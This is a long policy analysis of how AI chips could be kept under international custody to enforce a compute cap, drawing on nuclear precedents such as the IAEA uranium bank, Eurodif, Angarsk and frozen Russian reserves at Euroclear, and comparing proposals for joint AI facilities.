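Kazakhstan has kept its promises so far, but it has had little reason to break them. The bank holds 90 tonnes of LEU, enough to fill one large reactor, and the world has more than 400 reactors. Anyone who seized it would gain fuel that is normally for sale. According to an undated Astana Times report, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, no country had asked to buy any since the bank opened. The IAEA designed the bank to reassure fuel buyers, and no crisis has tested the clauses on confiscation.

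The uranium would be more tempting to a country that could enrich it further. At just under 5% enrichment, the 90 tonnes contain about 4.5 tonnes of uranium-235. The IAEA's rough measure of what a bomb requires is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, so a country with enough centrifuges could turn the stock into material for well over a hundred bombs. Kazakhstan has no plant that could do this. The same reasoning favours hosting the chips in a country without a frontier AI programme, and governments very worried about proliferation accepted it for the uranium bank.

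Chips are harder to protect than the uranium in one respect, because someone can misuse them without moving them. A thief has to remove uranium to use it, and inspectors who count and weigh the cylinders will notice. Someone could spend a week training a forbidden model on the chips, and afterwards the count would be correct and the seals on the building might still be intact. Inspectors at a depository with machines in use would have to check what the chips were computing, which inspectors at the uranium bank have never had to do.

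The chips would also be worth far more. A hall of 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price, 20 times the uranium bank's entire budget. The IAEA could replace lost LEU from several suppliers, but the most advanced AI chips come mostly from one company, so a host that held a large share of them would have something neither rival could quickly buy elsewhere.

A harder test may come from Iran. Al Arabiya's *Kazakhstan offers to take Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Kazakhstan offered to take Iran's highly enriched uranium if Tehran and Washington reached an agreement. The stock is about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Euronews (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the current IAEA head, thought both sides might accept a move and said there was a safe place for the material.

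The existing bank couldn't simply take in Iran's uranium. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026) points out that the bank's mandate covers only LEU for reactor fuel. Iran's uranium would need new legal documents, money, custody rules and probably a separate building. Tehran had not agreed to give up the uranium when the offer became public. If it ever does, Kazakhstan will be guarding material that Iran may want back and that other governments badly want to keep from Iran. A state hosting AI chips would be in much the same position.

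### Turkey's promise and Estonia's servers

The IAEA bought the uranium for the bank and is its sole owner. AI chips already belong to companies and governments that would probably refuse to give them away. An earlier plan for Iran shows how an owner could keep legal title while someone else holds the property.

In the Tehran Declaration of May 2010, Iran, Turkey and Brazil proposed that Iran send 1,200 kilograms of LEU to Turkey. In return, Iran would receive 120 kilograms of fuel for a research reactor within a year. The LEU would remain Iranian property while it was in Turkey, and Iran and the IAEA could post observers there. If the other governments didn't deliver the fuel, Turkey would return the LEU swiftly and unconditionally at Iran's request.

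The plan never took effect. The United States and its partners objected that Iran's stockpile had grown since they first discussed a swap, so removing 1,200 kilograms would now leave much more behind. They also objected that Iran was still enriching uranium to nearly 20%. The UN Security Council imposed new sanctions in June. The declaration is evidence that Iran would agree to place its uranium in a third country's custody at a time of deep mistrust. Nobody knows whether Iran would have shipped the uranium, or whether Turkey would have returned it against American wishes.

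After the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped most of its LEU, about 11 tonnes, to Russia and received natural uranium in exchange, according to Euronews. It therefore did not have to trust anyone to return its property. Chip owners might also prefer to receive something in exchange, such as guaranteed computing time on supervised machines, over a right of return that depends on future politics.

The second model is technologically closer to chip custody. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on what Estonia calls a data embassy, a set of Estonian government servers in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state. The servers hold copies of important Estonian databases so that Estonia's government can keep working after a severe cyberattack or even an occupation. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the protected rooms without Estonia's permission, much as they may not enter a foreign embassy.

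The data embassy shows that a state can place working computers abroad under a treaty and keep both title and control. But Luxembourg has little to gain from breaking this treaty, because Estonia could make new copies if it lost the servers, and the machines are not scarce. The arrangement also serves only Estonia's security. No third party relies on Luxembourg to restrict how Estonia uses its servers, whereas a chip depository would exist largely to restrict how owners use their chips.

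### A chip depository, step by step

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for holding AI chips in a neutral state, but these arrangements and the inspection rules in Scher and colleagues' draft can be combined into a design for a depository. It would have three main parties: the chips' owners, the host state, and an international body that both rivals helped to run.

The owners would keep title, as Iran would have done in Turkey. The international body would take legal possession and control, as the IAEA has in Kazakhstan. Immunity usually protects an organisation's own property, so the agreement with the host would need to extend it to chips that the body holds but does not own. The Kazakh agreement defines the IAEA's property to include assets that the agency only holds or administers. A similar clause would prevent the host from confiscating a company's chips and the company's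 creditors from seizing them through a local court.

The parties would settle the transit routes before any delivery. Chips can travel by air, so a landlocked host would depend less on its neighbours' railways than the uranium bank does, though aircraft still need permission to cross foreign airspace. In Kazakhstan, the IAEA must send a list of goods 90 days before a shipment and the route 30 days before. The draft AI treaty would require 14 days' notice to the treaty body. Inspectors would check serial numbers against the register when the chips left and when they arrived. The two rivals would probably insist on sending matched batches, so that neither gave up most of its chips while the other still had its own.

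When the crates arrived, inspectors would test a random sample of the chips to check that they were genuine and working. They would then seal the crates or, at a site where the chips were in use, the server racks and network cabinets. Each rival could add its own seal, since neither would fully trust the other's or the international body's.

The host's police would guard the outside, as in Kazakhstan. Inside, the depository should have resident staff from the international body and both rivals, with cameras and alarms that transmit directly to all of them. The uranium bank's exception for emergency entry would need tightening. Firefighters have to be able to enter without waiting for approval from abroad, but the host government could use an emergency as a pretext for taking over the depository. One safeguard is to cut power to the chips automatically, including power from the backup generators,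 whenever anyone enters without the resident staff.

Release would work differently from the Tehran plan, because an unconditional right of return would let an owner recall its chips just before a breakout. The owner should need the international body's approval, and the host should have no power to release chips by itself. If the body decided by consensus, as the executive council in the draft treaty would, each rival could block the other's requests. This is good for security, but an owner might reasonably fear never getting its chips back. To ease that fear, the agreement could let an owner have its chips destroyed and collect compensation, which would not return any computing power to it.

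The cost rules in the Kazakh agreement would be a reasonable starting point for relocation, but the host should also pay if it refuses to renew its hosting agreement. The host might not keep a promise to pay after a quarrel, so it could deposit money in a foreign account in advance. The parties should also choose a second host when they choose the first. The agreement with Kazakhstan doesn't name one, and finding the first took years of talks even without a crisis.

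The termination terms would need the largest change. A host in serious breach could keep control of the uranium bank for a year while the notice period ran. With 100,000 chips, even a few hours might be too long. The agreement should therefore require the chips to be disabled or powered down as soon as notice is given, and should keep the international body in control until the last crate has left. Arbitrators could settle financial claims later, but they would be far too slow to decide who should hold the chips in the meantime.

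### Idle storage or remote use

The depository could keep the chips switched off in crates or run them for their owners over the internet. Unlike uranium, which needs only periodic recertification of its cylinders, chips lose value in storage because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity. Large cloud companies write off their servers over roughly five or six years. If a $3 billion hall lost its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle would waste $600 million a year. A limit on chip production could slow this decline by keeping old chips scarce.

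| | Idle storage | Remote use |
|---|---|---|
| Power for 100,000 H100s | Little more than a warehouse needs | At least 70 megawatts, before cooling |
| Time before a seizer could start training | Probably months, to build or find a hall and install the chips | Possibly hours or days |
| Income for the owner | None | Continues, less the cost of operating abroad |
| Secrets at the site | None, if the owner has wiped the equipment | Model parameters and customers' data |
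| What inspectors must check | The number of chips and the seals | Also what the chips are computing |

Idle storage is much the safer of the two options if someone tries to seize the chips. A warehouse with an ordinary electricity connection can't power a training run, so whoever seized the chips would have to move them to a data center with enough power. With three days to respond, the other parties could tolerate a store of almost any size, provided they could find the chips and prevent their installation in that time. The owner also doesn't have to leave valuable software in a building where foreign inspectors work.

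But the owner loses all the income, which would be about $2.4 billion a year for a new 100-megawatt site, based on the Carnegie Endowment's figures. People would also lose the services those chips provide.

Remote use preserves most of this but brings back the problem of time. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a three-day response, the chips in the Abilene data centre alone would have to be split across 26 sites. The sites would have to be in different countries, or at least under separate control, because a host that seized several could try to link them. A host would also have to supply a great deal of electricity, and a country with that much cheap power and a large data-centre industry may not stay outside the AI race for long.

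A depository could reduce the danger by running only finished models, keeping its chips in the small, slowly linked groups that Scher and Thiergart propose, and storing the fast network equipment in another country. Whoever seized the chips could still use them to run copies of any dangerous model they already had.

The easiest chips to move would be those whose work inspectors can't verify, which the draft treaty keeps switched off. These chips already earn nothing, so their owners would pay for transport and insurance but lose no current income. Moving them to a neutral warehouse would also remove the chips that a government could switch back on most quickly after expelling the inspectors. Chips in daily use by customers could stay where they are, under inspection, until a host had shown it could look after the idle ones.

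## The case for a jointly owned AI facility

In a joint facility, American, Chinese and other engineers would run the machines together. They would work the same shifts, approve the computing jobs and hold the passwords, and their governments would jointly own the site. A neutral depository would also have resident staff from the United States and China, but they would only monitor it.

### What partners on site would add

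Joint staffing lets partner governments learn of misuse sooner. A partner country's engineer on the night shift can see an unscheduled training job when it starts and tell their government within minutes, while a visiting inspector has to reach the site, find something wrong and persuade people abroad that it matters. The time saved is greatest when the misuse is covert.

If partner engineers could cut the power themselves within an hour instead of three days, the largest tolerable site for 10^24 FLOP would grow from 9,700 chips to about 700,000. That is almost three times the estimated size of the Abilene site.

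The engineers would need authority to shut down the chips without asking anyone, because a government that meant to seize the hall would probably start by detaining the foreign staff, leaving them no time to wait for instructions. The chips should also shut down automatically if the foreign staff disappear from the control room. False alarms would be affordable, since a 100-megawatt site would lose about $7 million for each idle day, based on the Carnegie Endowment's revenue figures.

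A partner that seizes a site should also end up worse off, but whether it does depends on where the chips are. Suppose four states share 100,000 chips equally, with 25,000 in each country. A state that seizes its local site gives up its quarter share of the 100,000 chips and gets sole control of 25,000. It has as much computing power as before, and no longer has partners on site to stop it from breaking the cap.

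A partner that quits and keeps the chips on its soil loses computing only if its share of the computing is larger than the share of the chips it hosts. That can't be true of every partner if the partners host all the chips, because both sets of shares add up to 100%. It can be true if a neutral country hosts some of them. If it hosted half, and the four partners split the other half and all the computing equally, each partner would host 12.5% of the chips and use 25% of the computing, so a partner that quit would lose half its computing.

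A government that expected a decisive advantage from a forbidden model might still accept that loss. Leaving would be harder if its hospitals, universities and ministries used the facility every day. This is a reason to run the chips rather than store them. The drawback is that each partner's engineers would learn how to operate a large AI site, much as the partners in Urenco, a jointly owned European company, gained experience enriching uranium.

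### Four plans for shared AI development

The best-known plans for joint facilities come from people who want to build advanced AI together, or to control who builds it. An early example, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023), proposed a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most human work. Member states would ban training above a compute threshold outside the institution and make cloud companies enforce the ban. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and make them more capable only if it could show they were safe.

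*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a much more specific plan. It comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and is modelled on Intelsat, which several countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite communications system. Members of the proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would buy shares, hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI, and stop training frontier models on their own. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

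Other advocates of international control take the European Coal and Steel Community as a model. In 1952, only seven years after the Second World War, six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. A similar body for AI would have an executive able to act quickly, with ministers and a parliament to restrain it. It would start with the largest existing training centres and gradually merge them into a few remote sites. Once the situation was stable, it would return some of the computing capacity to member states, under quotas that took account of population and need.

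*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership that would not include the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with researchers, data and computing but too little of each to keep up alone. The memo projects that a leading computing cluster will cost over $20 billion in 2028, and argues that these countries should share such costs so that they need not depend on American or Chinese models.

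| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Coal-and-steel model | Bridge-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all, perhaps led by the US and China | US and eight partners; others may buy in | Any willing states, ideally including the US and China | Mid-sized AI powers, without the US and China |
| Site | One secure site in a neutral place | Half the data centres in the US, half in other founding states | A few remote sites, reached in stages | A few core facilities in member states |
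| Ownership | Collective support from members; legal title open | Shares, 52% of them American | Common control of most advanced computing; title open | Pooled computing and shared costs; title open |
| Voting rule | Open | Simple majority; two-thirds for major decisions | Strong executive; a large minority of states can impose a pause | Open, but quick decisions preferred |
| Protection against seizure | Guards, staff checks and isolation from the internet | Off-switches for founders and split model weights | Off-switches for states, with strikes as a last resort | Little use of chips abroad or under foreign ownership |

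### Who would belong, and where the chips would be

For the United States and China to both trust a cap, both need to take part in the facility with equal powers. MAGIC could offer this. In Forethought's proposal, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But only the founders would hold off-switches and pieces of the encrypted models, so China would have to rely on US allies to restrain the United States.

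A bridge-power partnership has the opposite weakness. By Abecassis and colleagues' estimates, the United States and China would have about 90% of the world's AI computing even if every other country pooled its chips. The pool would still be large enough to need inspection. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents, which could pass 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours if linked together.

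Such a partnership could also help a cap by giving countries other than the United States and China experience of running large data centres together. Its members could later supply staff or sites for a facility that held American and Chinese chips. Abecassis and colleagues don't propose this role for the partnership. It would also have its own frontier models, and the better those became, the less neutral its members would look as custodians.

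The four plans also differ in how much any one host country could seize. MAGIC's single site would let one government seize everything. Hausenloy and colleagues describe biometric locks, patrols, background checks and computers cut off from the internet. These measures would help against spies and careless employees, but they wouldn't stop the host's army. The plan also allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, mainly so that researchers could pursue different ideas. Placing them in different countries would also limit how much any one host could seize.

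Forethought's proposal divides the project's data centres among the founders, but it leaves half of the computing capacity in the United States, which is a lot for one founder to hold. If the project had a million H100-equivalents, the American half could perform 10^24 FLOP in 84 minutes and 10^26 FLOP in about six days. The United States could seize that half without crossing a border, and it has the people to use it.

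Forethought fairly treats Intelsat as evidence that many countries can jointly build a commercial technology. But Intelsat provides little evidence about whether a member would seize a shared AI facility, because its most valuable property was in orbit, where no member could send police to take it over.

An Uppsala University article on multinational AI partnerships (2026) reports that distributed training has matured rapidly and is weakening the need to put enormous numbers of chips in one place. This may let partners spread their chips across smaller halls in more countries and still use them together. But the same methods would help a government link two or three halls it had seized, so each site would need its own foreign staff and off-switch.

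### Votes, switches and split keys

Forethought proposes giving the United States 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% together, or just under 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to all countries that have agreed not to train frontier models on their own. Outside governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though only governments would get votes.

Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. None can pass without the United States, but it also needs the support of at least five of the other eight founders, so any four of them can block a major decision.

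The founders' rule is the more reliable of the two checks. If companies bought the whole 23% and their nonvoting shares weren't counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. Yet Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, includes a draft treaty that requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the founders' rule.

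The draft's list of major decisions includes choosing the AI company, deploying a model, releasing its weights and enforcing the agreement. Starting a training run isn't on the list, though development must follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. For a facility under a cap, permission to start a large run would be the most important decision. A facility that held American and Chinese chips should therefore require both countries' consent to start a large run and let either country stop it.

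As well as votes, Forethought's plan would give the leaders of every founding state access to switches to disable the data centres, in case the United States took them over after creating AGI. In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept this and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If ownership followed the shares, the other owners could destroy at most 48% of the chips. The United States would then need about twice as long for a forbidden run, which might be a matter of hours. The milder version would be easier to agree on but would protect the cap much less.

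The finished models would have a separate lock. Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. It suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that can split the key to the encrypted weights. To let any six of the nine founders recover a secret number s, a computer picks five random numbers and forms the polynomial

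f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives the value of f at a different point, such as f(1) or f(2). Six points determine this curve, just as two points determine a straight line. Setting x to zero gives s. With only five points, every possible value of s still fits. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five founders together learn nothing about the secret.

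Encrypting the model weights would prevent a government from simply copying the files and running them. Encryption offers less protection while a model is running, because the chips normally have to hold the weights in readable form, and whoever controls the facility may be able to extract them. It also would not stop anyone who seized the chips from using them to train a different model.

The coal-and-steel model would instead let a large minority of member states, perhaps 30%, pause development or switch off the machines even if the executive and most members objected. Two or three allies of a violator then couldn't protect it by withholding their votes. Any joint facility should require fewer votes to stop the machines than to start them, though whether such a switch would work during a seizure is partly a technical question.

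### From building AI to holding chips

Most of these plans were designed to produce the models that a strict cap would forbid. Forethought wants its project to carry out training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it has enough of a lead over competitors to slow down at dangerous moments. It accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. Outside the project, the draft treaty would require permission only for training above 10^27 FLOP. That is 1,000 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and more than ten times what most 2026 Claude models used. The threshold could change over time, but at that level rival projects could still do a lot of training without permission.

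MAGIC is closer to a compute cap, since it would ban large training runs everywhere else and lower the ban's threshold as algorithms improved. But it would still train advanced models itself, and it would leave chips outside the facility for narrower uses such as medical imaging. Those chips would need their own inspectors or custodian.

A laboratory that trains frontier models wants the best researchers it can recruit and the fastest possible links between its chips. Both would help anyone who seized the site. A custody site could manage with slow links between small groups of chips, and with technicians who can keep servers running but have never trained a large model. It would also have fewer secrets to keep from its partners, although customers' data and any models in use would still need protection.

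Partners would have less to gain from a custody site than from an AGI project. The project Forethought proposes would give them part-ownership of what may be the most valuable technology in history, whereas a facility under a cap would mostly offer income from running permitted models. Based on the Carnegie Endowment's figures, a quarter share in a new 100-megawatt site would bring in about $600 million a year before costs. That income would give a mid-sized country a good reason to stay, but it probably wouldn't keep the United States or China in if either thought it could win an AI race.

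Shared research could make a joint facility more attractive. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a safety project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. It also proposes a separate public-private body to widen access to advanced AI, which it compares to institutions that hold dangerous technologies, such as the uranium bank. Both could operate in a joint facility, as long as any training stayed under the limit.

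Under Forethought's plan, non-members that refrained from frontier training would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of the profits, while the others would lose AI-related trade. Similar terms would also suit a joint facility, which could offer computing time as the reward. Countries too small to be partners would then have something to lose if a partner seized the chips.

A jointly owned facility could begin the way the European Coal and Steel Community did. France proposed the Community in May 1950, six governments signed the treaty in April 1951, and its institutions were working by August 1952. This took about 27 months, much less time than the uranium bank took but far more than the 120 days in Scher and colleagues' draft. The Community also left the mines and steelworks in place, under their existing owners. Governments could likewise put joint staff into existing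 data centres before moving any chips, with Chinese engineers working in Texas and American engineers in China. The American and Chinese governments would both worry about espionage, but neither would have to give up its chips at the start.

### A body with too much power

The most serious objection to joint control is that it could create a body too powerful for its members to restrain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the first project to build AGI becomes in effect a world government. Even without such a speedup, whoever took control of a monopoly developer would have no strong competitor.

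Forethought's own work is divided on the question. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western efforts into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The note on the international project tentatively supports such a project. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, its author reports having become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

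Supporters reply that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of its members. Each government fears that the others will leave it powerless, so each will demand checks before it joins. Forethought adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. One leader might, but it is much less likely that most of the leaders in a coalition would. Supporters of the coal-and-steel model also expect power to concentrate in a single state or company if governments don't cooperate. They would limit what the body could do with advanced AI and let states switch off its machines without its consent.

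The strength of this argument depends on the alternative. A joint project spreads power more widely than a project run by the United States alone, but Forethought acknowledges that it is more centralised than regulated private development. The argument also holds only if the partners are strong enough to insist on the checks. Eight governments that together hold 15% of the shares would have to use their off-switches against the United States, which protects most of them militarily.

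A body that only looked after chips would be less dangerous than one that also developed AI, because it would have no frontier models or researchers to build them. Its partners also wouldn't need to put all the world's chips in its care. It could still do harm if one faction gained control of it, since it would hold the chips everyone else had given up. Uppsala University makes the related point that ownership by several states doesn't by itself incline a multinational developer towards safety.

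Immunity could make such a capture harder to stop. Keeping local officials out, as the uranium bank does, makes sense when the host is the main threat. But if the staff of an AI facility began a forbidden run, the same immunity would keep the local police out while the chips finished it. The host could be allowed to cut the electricity from outside, but then the backup generators would also have to be outside the fence.

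## Do host states keep their promises when relations break down? Eurodif and later cases

With either a neutral depository or a joint facility, some owners would have legal title and a treaty while another state held the chips. Iran was in a similar position after 1979. It had lent money to France and bought a stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company on French soil, before relations collapsed. A French parliamentary report, a series of court judgments and statements from both governments record what followed.

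### Why the plant was in France

Eurodif began as a European project to reduce dependence on American and Soviet uranium enrichment. According to Genton's *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1980), a report to the French Senate, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands left the early talks because they preferred centrifuges to the French process, and founded Urenco. Sweden also dropped out. France, Belgium, Italy and Spain went ahead, and Iran joined after the company was created in November 1973.

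The partners argued hard over the site. The Belgian and Italian sites were at least as good as the French one on economic and technical grounds, and Italy offered lower taxes. France won because its Atomic Energy Commission was promoting the project and owned the technology. The 15-billion-franc plant went to Tricastin in the Rhône valley, and French firms got about three-quarters of the orders. Genton lists another advantage of hosting the plant, which is that France, unlike its partners, avoided the political risk of depending on foreign soil for a vital part of its fuel supply.

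Cogema, the commission's fuel company, owned 36.53% of Eurodif directly. Italy had 16.25%, and Belgium and Spain had 11.11% each. The remaining 25% belonged to Sofidif, a joint company in which Cogema held 60% and Iran's atomic energy organisation 40%. Iran therefore had an indirect 10% interest in Eurodif. This gave it little control, because Cogema held a majority of Sofidif and, directly and through Sofidif, 51.53% of Eurodif.

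Each country could take enriched uranium in proportion to its stake. At full capacity, the plant would supply about a hundred 900-megawatt reactors, so Iran's 10% share would have fuelled about ten. Under what is called a black-box arrangement, the foreign partners received enriched uranium but had no access to the enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* notes that this lowers the risk of the technology spreading, but leaves the partners without information they may need to judge decisions about the plant.

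Iran was a lender and customer as well as a shareholder. In February 1975, it agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. In 1977, it paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

### Iran pulls out and France keeps the money

The government that took power in Iran's 1979 revolution did not want the Shah's nuclear programme. Iran stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and stopped paying what it owed as a shareholder and customer. In June 1979 it formally told the company that it would not meet its purchase commitments. Eurodif's first delivery of enriched uranium to Iran was not due until January 1981, so France had not missed any deliveries by then.

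Eurodif and Sofidif took Iran to arbitration. Eurodif put its losses for 1981 to 1990 at more than 9 billion francs, about $2 billion at the exchange rate of the time. At the two companies' request, a Paris court also attached the loan, which barred the Atomic Energy Commission and the French state from repaying Iran while the dispute continued. The order took effect in October 1979.

Iran fought the attachment for almost ten years, arguing that a foreign state's property is immune from such measures. *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, recounts the case. An appeal court in Paris sided with Iran in 1982, reasoning that the money would become ordinary public funds once France had repaid it. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984. A second appeal court upheld the attachment in 1986,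 and the Court of Cassation dismissed Iran's last appeals in March 1989. It held that a state loses its immunity when the attached funds were meant for a commercial activity and the claim arises from that same activity. A court may infer the funds' purpose from other agreements even if the contract doesn't state it.

That rule could matter to a government that rents out chips it keeps abroad, because renting out computers is a commercial activity. Iran's loan lacked the treaty protection from courts that the IAEA's uranium in Kazakhstan has.

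France repaid some of the loan before the courts had finished. In October 1986 the two governments agreed on a partial repayment. The Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986) reported that France did not contest the debt but countered with much larger claims of its own. Pro-Iranian militiamen in Lebanon were then holding eight French hostages, and their demands included repayment of the loan. Both governments denied any connection. Iran's state news agency announced the first $330 million in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989) reported that France had repaid $630 million by September 1989.

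Arbitrators were meanwhile hearing related disputes over power stations that French companies were to build in Iran. They ordered the reactor builder Framatome to pay Iran about $110 million, according to MEES's *Arbitrators Order Framatome to Pay Iran FF550mn* (1991). MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991) reports that eight months later, arbitrators ordered Iran to pay Framatome and two other firms about $716 million over a cancelled order.

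France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran got back $1.6 billion in total, covering the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation, partly through an export insurer. American consumer prices had risen to about two and a half times their 1975 level, so the repayment was worth less in real terms than the original loan. Iran also kept its stake in Sofidif.

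### Who broke the bargain?

Eurodif never delivered any nuclear fuel to Iran. By 1991 Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and was asking for enriched uranium under the old contract, but France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. In April 2007, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran was still a shareholder, but by then France was also withholding its dividends because a UN Security Council resolution had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

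Iran gave its version in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). Iran called it astonishing that it had not received any enrichment services, even though it held 10% of Eurodif and had lent $1 billion at a crucial moment. The note does not mention that Iran cancelled its purchases in 1979. Iran also accused France of illegally holding 50 tonnes of Iranian natural uranium, which a French company had agreed to process under a separate 1977 contract. According to Iran, the French government blocked delivery despite a court decision in Lausanne.

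The note contains similar complaints about the United States and Germany. The United States stopped a shipment of fuel for Tehran's research reactor in 1980, and Iran never recovered the more than $2 million it had paid. In Germany, a court ordered Siemens to hand over 110 tonnes of enriched uranium, but the government refused permission. Iran eventually sold its uranium to Urenco in 2003.

France has the stronger case on the original break. Iran walked away from a long-term contract before the other side had breached it, and a company that had built capacity for Iran could reasonably claim damages. France's refusal to deliver after 1991 is also defensible if Iran gave up its right to the uranium in the settlement, as the ministry maintains. France's position on the 50 tonnes is harder to defend. If Iran's account is accurate, France, as host, plainly refused to release material that belonged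 to someone else, and that resembles the case of stored chips more closely than the loan does.

Italy fared much better than Iran in Eurodif, although both had rights to more enrichment than they wanted. Delays in Italy's nuclear programme left it with more than it could use, so it negotiated its stake down from 25% to 16.25%. Iran stopped paying, at a time when its relations with France were getting worse. Good relations probably helped Italy more than any particular clause did.

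The dispute made Iran more determined to enrich uranium at home. When Russia proposed that Iran enrich uranium only through a joint venture on Russian soil, the Arms Control Association suggested that Eurodif might explain Tehran's reluctance. At later talks in Vienna about foreign fuel, The Hindu reported, Iran wanted France left out because France had failed to deliver in the past. The choice of host country was again a sticking point in the 2025 talks on a regional enrichment consortium. An owner that loses access to its chips might likewise start building a secret stock at home, which would weaken the cap even if the host never misused the chips it held.

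### Ukraine's tenth of Angarsk

Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, in 2007. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* says its purpose is to assure access to enrichment without transferring the technology. Foreign members own shares in the centre and can buy its services, but they cannot see how its enrichment technology works, as World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* explains.

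Ukraine depended on Russia for most of its enrichment, and in 2008 it agreed to join. Its state company Nuclear Fuel became a shareholder on 5 October 2010 (Kyiv Post, 2010). Russia then held 80% of the shares, and Kazakhstan and Ukraine held 10% each (WISE Uranium Project). Ukraine's stake was the same size as Iran's in Eurodif.

In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. More than a year later, *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015), a newsletter article from Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, still listed Ukraine as a member of the Angarsk centre. This suggests that Russia did not expel Ukraine at the first opportunity. There seems to be no public record of Russia confiscating Ukraine's stake or of Ukraine selling it, and it is unclear what has happened to the stake since the full-scale invasion of 2022. The 2015 list doesn't show that Ukraine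 could have obtained uranium from Angarsk if it had needed some, and after 2022 it would have been reckless to count on it.

Kazakhstan, which stayed on good terms with Russia, had no such trouble leaving a similar venture. It sold its Russian partner all but one of its shares in an enrichment company separate from the Angarsk centre, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020). It kept the last share so that cooperation could continue, and both countries remained active in the Angarsk centre.

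### Russia's reserves in Belgium

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union blocked the Russian central bank from using its reserves in EU countries. Most of these reserves are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities and cash for banks and governments, according to dpa-AFX's *Festgesetztes Russen-Geld* (2026). The central bank still owns the assets but can't sell or withdraw them.

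By late 2026, Euroclear and Russia's central bank were suing each other. In May a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay about $250 billion in damages. In June Euroclear sued the central bank in Belgium to block that ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Euroclear lost an appeal in Russia in July and a further appeal in October, according to *Euroclear scheitert mit Revision vor russischer Justiz*, from the Belgian broadcaster BRF. In September the central bank challenged the EU regulation that prevents it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear. *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the freeze as indefinite.

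Russia's wins in its own courts have not released the reserves. They may help it seize Euroclear assets that those courts can reach, but that would be retaliation rather than recovery. Chip owners might want similar leverage over the host, such as having the host deposit money in the owners' banks. But a deposit would not get the chips back any sooner, and a host that expected to lose it might refuse to take the chips.

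The EU regulation that blocks Russia's claim binds Belgium whatever its own government prefers. So if rivals negotiate only with the government of a small EU host state, other governments could decide what happens to the rivals' chips in a crisis.

### What the owners kept and what they lost

| | Iran and Eurodif | Ukraine and Angarsk | Russia and Euroclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Iran: a 10% indirect interest and a $1 billion loan claim | Ukraine's state company: 10% of the shares | Russia's central bank |
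| Possession | France, for both plant and money | Russia | Euroclear, in Belgium |
| Use | Other partners and customers used the plant; Iran got no fuel | Right to buy services, of doubtful value after 2014 | Blocked for the owner |
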